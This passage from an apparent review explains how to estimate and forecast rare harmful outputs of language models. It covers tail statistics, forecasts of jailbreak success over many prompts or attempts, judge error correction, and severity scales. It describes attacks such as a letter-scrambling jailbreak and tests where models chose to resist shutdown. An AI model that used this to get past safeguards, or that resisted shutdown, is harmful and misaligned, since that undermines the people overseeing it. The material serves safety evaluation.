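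Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The highest-reward string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of 13.35 while raising the mean reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against an easily exploited tail in that model, but it doesn't rule one out, because the search covered a tiny share of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

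Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee that more optimisation improves true quality also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't. They suggest this is why quality fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises later results, in which optimisation tends to stay useful when true quality has the heavier tail and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison.

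Measurements from 2026 also mostly find light tails in open reward models. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 rewards for each of two partial answers to a mathematics problem, and the upper tails closely followed a bell curve. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They had to create heavy tails to study them, for example by raising the rewards to the eighth power. They also prove that replacing the KL penalty with a limit on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely, keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

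If the original rewards behind those artificial tails follow a bell curve, their eighth powers have a tail heavy enough for Kwa and colleagues' theorem but a tail index ξ of zero. The same is true of the lognormal distribution. An estimate of ξ near zero therefore doesn't mean the KL penalty is safe, because distributions with ξ = 0 can have tails far heavier than an exponential curve at any level that matters in practice.

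In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" to mean almost the opposite of what it usually means. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. They measure heaviness by κ, where the chance of scoring within a small distance d of the maximum is d^(1/κ). The tail index in the usual sense is −κ, so their heaviest tails have the most negative tail indices. They estimated κ from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found that it varied widely from prompt to prompt, which a single figure for a reward model would hide. They also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can mislead when the rewards form several clusters.

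### What the theorems assume

The basic theorems assume independent outcomes from one unchanging distribution. Repeated responses to the same prompt aren't independent, and a new version of a model has a new distribution. Similarly, Coles points out that a 1,000-year sea level has a clear meaning only if the climate stays stable.

The theorems also require a scale that distinguishes among the most severe harms. On a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, every score above 4 exceeds it by 1, so a tester has no spread of excesses to fit. A continuous classifier score between 0 and 1 can meet this requirement, but the scale itself sets the upper limit, so a negative ξ is evidence that the scores are capped at 1, not that harm has a maximum.

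Even with an ideal score, the generalized Pareto curve is exact only in the limit, as the threshold approaches the highest possible value. For example, a bell curve has no maximum and a tail index (ξ) of zero, but a generalized Pareto curve fitted to its top 1% has a ξ of about −0.1 and an upper limit roughly six standard deviations above the mean. A tester who trusted that fitted curve would call larger values impossible, when they are only extremely rare.

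The most serious problem for AI safety is still a separate failure mode that the test never triggers, such as the rare recommendation of a lethal dose. Suppose the chance that a response's severity exceeds x is normally e^(−x), but one response in 100,000 fails in a different way, with a severity near 20. About 90% of tests with 10,000 responses will contain none of these rare failures. In those tests, the generalized Pareto curve will fit very well, with ξ near 0 and σ near 1, and the estimated chance that severity exceeds 15 will be about three in ten million. The true chance is about one in 100,000, more than 30 times higher. The theorem still holds, but only for thresholds far above any severity in the sample.

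Extreme value theory is better suited to outcomes that grow gradually and that a tester can measure on an open-ended scale. Examples are the money an agent loses in a trading simulation, the hours a service is down, or the length of a runaway response, which Eshra and colleagues measured directly. A tester with several thousand exceedances could estimate ξ for these outcomes to within a few hundredths and check whether it stays the same as the threshold rises.

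## Can a small test forecast the worst case in a large deployment?

A provider that has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how dangerous the worst of the next 100,000 will be. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, proposed forecasting this by applying extreme value theory to each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful response, not to the harm scores of responses. A prompt that draws a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and one that does so once in a billion will probably both draw only harmless responses in a small test, but the first is much more likely to fail later. Elicitation probabilities capture that difference, so a tester can look for a trend in them even when every response in the test was harmless.

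### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds:

P(p(x) ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

Q(1,000), for example, is the 99.9th percentile of p(x) and a rough forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.6 when p is one in a million, 0.4 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%. They assume that these scores have a Gumbel tail. The share of prompts above a high score ψ, written S(ψ), then falls exponentially:

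ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The estimates of a and b come from only the ten highest scores in the test. The highest of m scores gets a share of about 1/m, the second-highest about 2/m, and so on. Ordinary least squares then fits a line to the ten points.

Let ψₙ be the score that corresponds to Q(n). One prompt in n scores above it, so ln S(ψₙ) = −ln n. Substituting this into the equation of the line gives

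−ln n = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last step with −b instead of +b, which appears to be a slip. An independent analysis by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, uses the version derived here. Converting the score back to a probability gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a).

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is 10^(−6) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it again gives 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000, so the forecasts are about 0.002 and 0.017. With the printed sign, the same line would put Q(100) at 99% instead of one in a million.

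The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 1. If Q(n) itself rose 100-fold with each tenfold increase in prompts, it would reach 1 at 100,000 prompts and 100 at a million, which is impossible for a probability.

The case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on an analogy. As developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Jones and colleagues suggest that picking the worst of more and more prompts is a similar kind of optimization. Extreme value theory also allows two other types of tail, so the Gumbel tail is an assumption that needs testing.

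### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues, who call prompts queries, forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The forecast is Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. If Q(n) = τ, the forecast is 1/n.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that n prompts, with one response each, produce the behaviour at least once. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)), and the forecast comes from simulating prompts with the fitted tail.

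In the example above, the worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%. About one prompt in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. The aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%, even though no single prompt is likely to have an elicitation probability near that level.

If prompts arrive independently, the expected aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − μ)^n, where μ is the true mean of p(x), so for a given n the risk depends only on the mean. The mean is hard to estimate because about 90% of it in this example comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000. A typical test with 1,000 prompts would put μ at about an eighth of its true value. Here the tail forecast is a way to improve the estimate of the mean rather than a substitute for the mean.

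### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that the tested model would respond with one fixed sentence containing the answer, or the probability of a key word in that sentence given the words before it. Both can be calculated from token probabilities with little compute. But the first measure excludes every other wording of the same answer, and using the second means assuming that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

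To test the forecasts of worst-query risk, the researchers sampled 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which instead fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extends that. In a second group of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. Each question had two options, and p was the probability of choosing the misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown.

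| Forecast | Probability measured | Typical error, fitted line | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | Fixed sentence | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | Key word | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | Fixed sentence | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Chosen option | factor of 1.14 | factor of 1.32 |
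| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Chosen option | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. The fitted line did better in every row, which is good evidence that fitting a curve to all the scores loses information contained in the highest ones.

In absolute terms, the forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were rough. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Some of the large errors may not matter in practice, because some plotted probabilities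 are as low as about 10^(−40). A forecast of 10^(−30), for example, is harmless even if it is 1,000 times too low.

The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time. But even a forecast exactly equal to the true Q(n) would be lower than the highest of n probabilities about 63% of the time, because the chance that all n fall below Q(n) is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. The line's 34% therefore suggests that its forecasts of Q(n) tend to be too high, which is safer than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to the way the fit ranks the scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is about a one-in-1,800 event, but the fit treats it as one in 1,001.

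For misaligned choices, the method's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring actual harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted a response as useful to an attacker if it contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for forecasts that used the highest elicitation probability in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, the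 method predicted the increase past 50% in 75% of cases. These results are encouraging, but the deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the experiment left out substances for which a prompt had already reached 50% in a preliminary test of 100.

### What ten points can support

The ten highest of 1,000 scores run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. The line fitted to the ten highest scores therefore covers only a factor of ten in rarity, however large the test is, and many curves look straight over so short a range.

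Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten points give an uncertain slope. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, discuss the same kind of fit for quantities such as city populations. The slope corresponds to k here, and for a line with a free intercept its large-sample standard error is k√(2/10), or about 45% of k. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 0.017. Moving k by one standard error while keeping Q(1,000) fixed would lower the forecast to 0.003 or raise it to 0.06, depending on the direction. A 95% interval would run from about 0.0002 to 0.13.

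Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which test set is used, and leave error bars to later work. When they averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency for misuse over many random test sets, the typical error fell from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4. A developer with only one test set can't do this, but could at least resample the prompts to see how much the forecast changes.

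The method also assumes that the test and the deployment draw prompts from the same distribution. Even if they do, the test can miss a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 50%, a test with 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of them. The line might then forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts, when the true figure is almost certainly at least 50%.

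Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates when they used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. The deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, so this is stronger evidence against relying on the method than an error in a much longer extrapolation would be. The prompts in the misuse experiments were probably more alike than prompts from real users, because one model generated them all, following one set of instructions for each question.

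Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish three sources of error in the forecast. The first is chance in the ranking of prompts, which affects every model in the same way, apart from scale. The second is curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third is the absence of rare kinds of prompt from the test, which makes the forecast too low. Collecting more prompts of the common kinds doesn't remove this third error, because they may provide no information about the rare ones.

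One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and the training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But training only for forecast accuracy can make the model less safe. In a version without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks the parts of each training update that would raise a prompt's risk.

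No test so far covers the scale of a large deployment. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues' longest extrapolation was from 100 prompts to 90,000. Their forecasts of aggregate risk went up to 500,000 prompts, but beyond 100,000 they reused the same prompts, so those results don't test the method on rarer ones. Their summary on Anthropic's website mentions forecasting for millions of queries from a few thousand, and they argue in the paper that even billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

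Forecasting is harder than that suggests, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line over six factors of ten when the fit covers only one. In the worked example, the forecast for a billion prompts is 45%, but changing k by one standard error in either direction moves it to as low as 9% or as high as 76%. The formula also approaches 100% as n grows whenever the slope a is negative, so it can't describe a model whose highest elicitation probability levels off at 5%.

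Another obstacle is that measuring p(x) takes more computation for harmful responses than for a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, and a similar forecast for reworded requests has already used the estimates from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker may also keep trying the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts (ASR@N) from a smaller number of attempts at each request. Each attempt draws a new adversarial wording, response and judgment. Let θ be the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the share of requests that haven't succeeded after N attempts is the mean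 of (1 − θ)^N across requests.

Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N only changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

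1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

For large N, this is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). A tester finds the α and β that best explain the number of successes for each request, using a Beta-Binomial model because the counts are themselves noisy. The most accurate forecast starts from the success rate already observed after n attempts:

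1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the overall rate can still follow a power law because some requests have tiny success probabilities. As the easier requests succeed, the hard ones make up more of what is left, which slows the overall decline. A power law appears only if enough requests have θ near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group in the paper's jailbreak data, and the success rate of attacks on it rose faster than a power law would give.

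Feng and colleagues tested their forecast on 159 harmful requests, with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a baseline that treats each observed success rate as exact.

This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the success rate already seen after 100. Its error is mostly the rise in the success rate after that point, and the new method predicted most of that rise. For example, for an attack on GPT-4.1 mini that scrambled letters and capitals, the baseline forecast was 77.2%, the new method's was 89.4%, and the true rate was 92.6%. Of the new method's 12 forecasts, nine were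 too low, two were too high, and one was exact, though in that case every request had already succeeded within 100 attempts.

The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, the scrambling attack succeeded less often than another attack, but it had overtaken that attack by the 15th attempt.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already used a Beta-Binomial model to forecast success rates over repeated attempts at mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The model did better than a straight line fitted to success rates on logarithmic axes, which sometimes predicted rates above 100%. The points used to fit such a line come from the same data and have unequal errors, but least squares treats them as independent and equally precise. The ten ranked scores in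 Jones and colleagues' method have the same problem.

The assumption of a Beta distribution can also fail. The distribution passed a test of fit in nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 cases. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta curve couldn't describe results in which some requests succeeded nearly every time and many others rarely did. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success over many attempts doesn't follow a clean power law.

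### Opposite ends of one distribution

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more prompts, so their forecast depends on the upper end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities. Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts at the same requests, so theirs depends on the lower end, where the hardest requests lie. A provider needs the first forecast to learn whether any of a billion different prompts will reliably cause a failure, and the second if it is worried about attackers who can automate thousands of attempts at one request. Accuracy in one is not evidence of accuracy in the other, and neither forecast accounts for how severe the harm would be.

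The Beta model is also limited because it implies that every request eventually succeeds. The 89.4% forecast for GPT-4.1 mini corresponds to an α of about one-third, which would leave about 1% of requests unbroken after a million attempts. If 5% of requests can never succeed, the unbroken share will stop falling at 5%. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, but 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

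## Can harm scores be trusted at the extremes?

Most of the bounds and forecasts described so far assume that the judge's labels are correct. Real judges make mistakes, and false alarms distort the results more as harm gets rarer, because nearly every response is then harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

Suppose 100 of a million responses are harmful. A judge catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 harmful responses and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. In total, it flags 0.109% of responses, about 11 times the true harm rate of 0.01%.

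Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the social media company Pinterest deals with this problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They point out that missed cases can at most reduce a measured rate to zero, while false alarms can multiply a low rate by any factor. For the judge in the example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 1%, and below that the flag rate is higher than the true rate.

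Real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that scored an attacked run above a normal one about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, the detector still gave 12 false alerts for every true one. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), people judged 3.1% of responses to benign prompts harmful, while automated judges flagged nearly eight times as many.

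### Correcting the flag rate

If θ is the true rate of harm, the expected flag rate is

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + false-positive rate × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (flag rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.10899% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is the true rate of 100 harmful responses per million. But if the tester believes the false-positive rate is 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the estimate becomes −11 per million, and if they believe it is 0.09%, the estimate becomes 211 per million.

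Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. They use the correction to estimate the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for harmful ones. Write s for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and q for the flag rate among n responses. If people have checked the judge on m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

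[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)².

With a million test responses, 100,000 checked harmless responses and 100 checked harmful ones, the standard error is about 117 per million, which is larger than the true rate of 100 per million. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, and less than 0.1% from uncertainty about the sensitivity. Reducing the false-positive rate's contribution to a standard error of 10 per million would require about 12 million checked harmless responses, far more than the test contains.

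The denominator, s − f, is a common summary of a judge's quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking it before trusting a corrected estimate, because the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. The judge in the example has an excellent score of 0.9, but the correction is still nearly useless because harm is so rare.

Comparing two models adds another risk, because a judge may have different error rates on each. Suppose both models give 100 harmful responses per million, but the judge's false-positive rate is 0.10% for the first and 0.12% for the second, perhaps because the second writes longer warnings that mention dangerous things. A tester who uses 0.10% for both will estimate 100 harmful responses per million for the first and 322 for the second. Fiedler found this kind of error in a test of two models on biology questions.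 Applying the judge's error rates on one model to the other gave a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

### What human review repairs

People can read all 1,090 flagged responses and discard the 1,000 false alarms. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm 90 harmful responses, which is close to the true number. Reviewing flags takes little work when there are few of them, and it removes false alarms, the error that matters most when harmful responses are rare.

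But it doesn't find the ten harmful responses the judge missed. Those are scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is compatible with up to about 300 missed cases. The reviewers would then know that at least 90 responses were harmful, but they couldn't rule out several hundred.

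The same gap affects results with no flagged responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge with a sensitivity of only about 0.2 for faults in agents that handle transactions. It argues that without independent human checks, a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. If those checks establish a sensitivity of 0.2, the usual upper bound becomes five times higher, so 10,000 responses without a flag give a bound of 0.15% instead of 0.03%. If the judge never detects some kind of failure, unflagged responses give no evidence about how common that kind is, however many there are.

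Published error rates need careful reading here. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts that disclosed private information, and had people check both flagged and unflagged posts. They found six disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, which the paper reports as a false-negative rate of 1.7%. That figure is the share of unflagged posts that contained disclosures, not the share of disclosures that the model missed. At the same rate, a million unflagged posts would contain about 17,000 missed disclosures.

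Pinterest uses importance sampling to search for missed cases more efficiently. A separate model gives each post a risk score, and posts with high scores are more likely to be sampled. Dobi and colleagues found that this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The gain depends on the risk model giving high scores to violations that the judge might miss. If both miss the same kind of violation, the sample will contain few examples of it.

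### Grades are not quantities

Expected shortfall averages severity scores, so equal differences in score must represent equal differences in harm. Most judges give ordinal grades, which show that a 5 is worse than a 4 but not by how much.

Suppose models G and H each give 100 responses, 90 of which get the lowest grade, 1. G's other ten responses all get a 4, while H's other ten get five 5s and five 2s. A tester could keep the grades as they are or relabel grades 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, which preserves their order.

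| Statistic | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall at 90%, grades 1 to 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Expected shortfall at 90%, grades 1 to 1,000 | 200 | 505 |
| Share of responses above the third grade | 10% | 5% |
| Share of responses above the fourth grade | 0% | 5% |

G looks worse on the first scale and H on the second. The ranking by mean also reverses, which is why severity-weighted averages depend so heavily on their weights. The exceedance probabilities in the last two rows are the same on both scales because they depend only on the order of the grades. The ranking by value at risk doesn't change either. With these statistics, the tester still has a choice to make, since G is worse above the third grade and H is worse above the fourth, but has to state it openly as a threshold.

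If two models' exceedance curves don't cross, changing the numbers assigned to the grades without changing their order can't reverse the models' ranking by expected shortfall. A tester with ordinal grades can check for a crossing first, and state the assigned numbers whenever they report expected shortfall. More data won't remove the dependence on those numbers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that average ordinal scores as if the grades were equally spaced.

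Grades can also fail to work as a scale at all. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They fitted a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing, in which the odds of giving grade k instead of k − 1 depend on four things:

ln(odds) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the rater − threshold for grade k.

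On a working scale, the thresholds rise with the grade, but for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were mostly out of order. When two neighbouring thresholds are out of order, the grade between them is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. The models' overall ranking of comments still matched the human ranking closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The models also agreed well with one another about violence, so agreement between judges is not evidence that the grades form a usable scale.

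The comments were written by people, not language models, and the human raters had trouble with the genocide scale too. But the result suggests that a judge can rank responses well overall and still grade the most severe ones unreliably, and those grades determine expected shortfall.

### How well do judges recognize severe harm?

Yang and colleagues built HarmMetric Eval to test nearly 20 ways of scoring harm. Each harmful prompt comes with four harmful responses and eight that are safe, irrelevant or useless. A method gets full credit for a prompt only if it scores all four harmful responses above the other eight. The best method scored 0.823 out of 1. It counted the words a response shared with a known harmful answer, so it can't be used where no such answer exists. The best judge that worked from written instructions scored 0.750.

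Some of the errors were at the top of the scale. One judge gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 to replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide attached, although its instructions said to treat such replies as safe. Another judge, which used a five-point scale, gave an average of 4.66 to replies that only repeated the prompt, but 4.01 to harmful replies obtained with one kind of jailbreak. Some of those harmful replies refused at first and then complied. Expected shortfall uses the highest scores, so with this judge it would count many useless replies among the worst cases and leave out some of the dangerous ones.

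*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to jailbreak attempts that one automated judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, people found only 22% of the responses harmful, although its printed percentages are reversed. One of the four other judges tested on these labels did little better than chance. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that it scored a harmful response above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem.

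These results are for hard cases, because the labels cover only flagged responses. They leave out the many plain refusals that judges recognize easily, as well as any harm the first judge missed. Judges do much better on easier samples. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), language models and people gave the same grade from 1 to 5 to about 87% of final responses, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. But that check used a balanced sample of 80 examples, too few to verify a false-positive rate as low as the 0.1% in the example. Even if all 80 had been harmless and the judge had made no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 3.7%.

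Evidence is mixed on whether harm scores can be trusted for the most dangerous subjects. *FUSE* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of three experts in chemical and biological safety. On 50 responses scored for harm, the judge came closest to the experts where the content was most harmful, but on 50 transcripts that tested models' defences, it understated the danger most in the least safe ones. The experts also used the scale differently from one another. Their average harm scores were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100, and one never used the top marks.

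*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) fits tail curves to the severity of factual errors, which two language models graded on a nine-level scale. The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was below the usual target of 0.6. The paper argues that averaging the two grades reduces noise, but averaging reduces only independent grading errors, not those the two models share. Shared grading errors can change the shape of a fitted tail, as can a cap on the scores.

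### A scale with two reference points

One way to make severity more than a grade is to measure it against fixed points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two. The baseline value, V₀, is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the AI agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it comes from the simplest possible random process that is independent of those preferences. An agent's performance V, which is also an expected value, is η-catastrophic if

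V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀, for η between 0 and 1.

The degree of harm is 0 when an agent performs at the baseline and 1 when it performs as badly as the orthogonal value. In the paper's simple grid world example, the baseline V₀ is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value V⊥ is 0. An agent with an expected value of 7.5 therefore has a degree of harm of only 0.04, and an agent with an expected value of 3.9 has a degree of 0.5.

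The paper also gives an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. If a person has spent a long time building a city, the orthogonal value corresponds to something like a random heap of blocks in its place. A malicious agent could do worse by building a city that the person hates. Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value because they are concerned with agents that pursue the wrong goal, not agents that set out to do harm.

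This scale avoids arbitrary grades, since adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them by a positive number leaves η unchanged. But it measures an average. Suppose an agent in the grid world has a 1% chance of reducing the value to 0 and otherwise achieves 8. Its expected value is 7.92, above the baseline, so the definition doesn't count its performance as harmful. A tester interested in rare disasters would have to place each outcome on the scale separately and then apply a tail statistic. The paper contains no measurements, and estimating either reference value for a real deployment would be very difficult.

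### From harmful text to harm in the world

Marklund and colleagues' scale applies to states of the world, whereas most harm scores describe text. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. HarmMetric Eval is stricter and requires a harmful response to be useful for its purpose. Even a useful response causes harm only if someone acts on it. The expected harm it adds is roughly

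chance that someone acts on it × increase in their chance of success × damage if they succeed.

The middle term can be zero even for an accurate and alarming answer, if the reader could easily have found the same information elsewhere. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which compare what people can do using a model with what they can do using no model or a different one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial on biological weapons that found no gain over a comparable open model. This is evidence that releasing Beam would add little to the existing risk, but it doesn't show that Beam's answers are harmless, because both models might help someone make a weapon. For chemical weapons, the report describes a multiple-choice knowledge test and warns that a higher score doesn't by itself demonstrate the ability to make or use a weapon.

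Technical knowledge is also only part of an attack. For its assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recruited 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones, with backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing. Such studies come closer to measuring real harm than text scores do, but they still measure what people could do rather than what they will do.

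The link between output and harm is more direct when the text itself does the harm, as with abuse, or when an agent acts. A tester can check whether the agent in Gray Swan's benchmark deleted another team's file, and how large the file was, without asking a judge how harmful the run looked. For content that people read, Pinterest weights each violating post by how many times users saw it, which measures exposure but not injury. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this measure and confirmed user reports. Many users never report what they see, so the weak correlation doesn't show which measure better reflects the harm people suffer.

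## What if prompts change, attackers adapt or failures come together?

A tail estimate depends on the distribution of prompts as well as the model, even with a perfect judge. Forecasts from small tests assume that this distribution stays the same after release. If it changes, the failure rate can rise or fall by a large factor even though the model is the same.

Suppose a model receives two kinds of prompt. Ordinary prompts have an elicitation probability of one in ten million. A rare kind, perhaps questions about one unusual drug combination, has an elicitation probability of 10%. If a share w of all prompts belongs to the rare kind, the failure rate is

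μ = w × 0.1 + (1 − w) × 0.0000001.

When w is 1 in 100,000, μ is about 1.1 in a million. If a news story makes more people ask about the drugs and w rises to 1 in 1,000, μ rises 91-fold, to about 100 in a million. A service with a million prompts a day would go from about one failure a day to about 100.

The jump is this large because nearly all the failures come from the rare kind of prompt. If ordinary prompts failed once in 1,000 tries instead, the same change in w would raise the failure rate by only 10%. A tester who knows the failure rate of each kind can recompute μ for any new mix. But a small test of the old mix will probably contain no rare prompts, so the tester may not know they exist.

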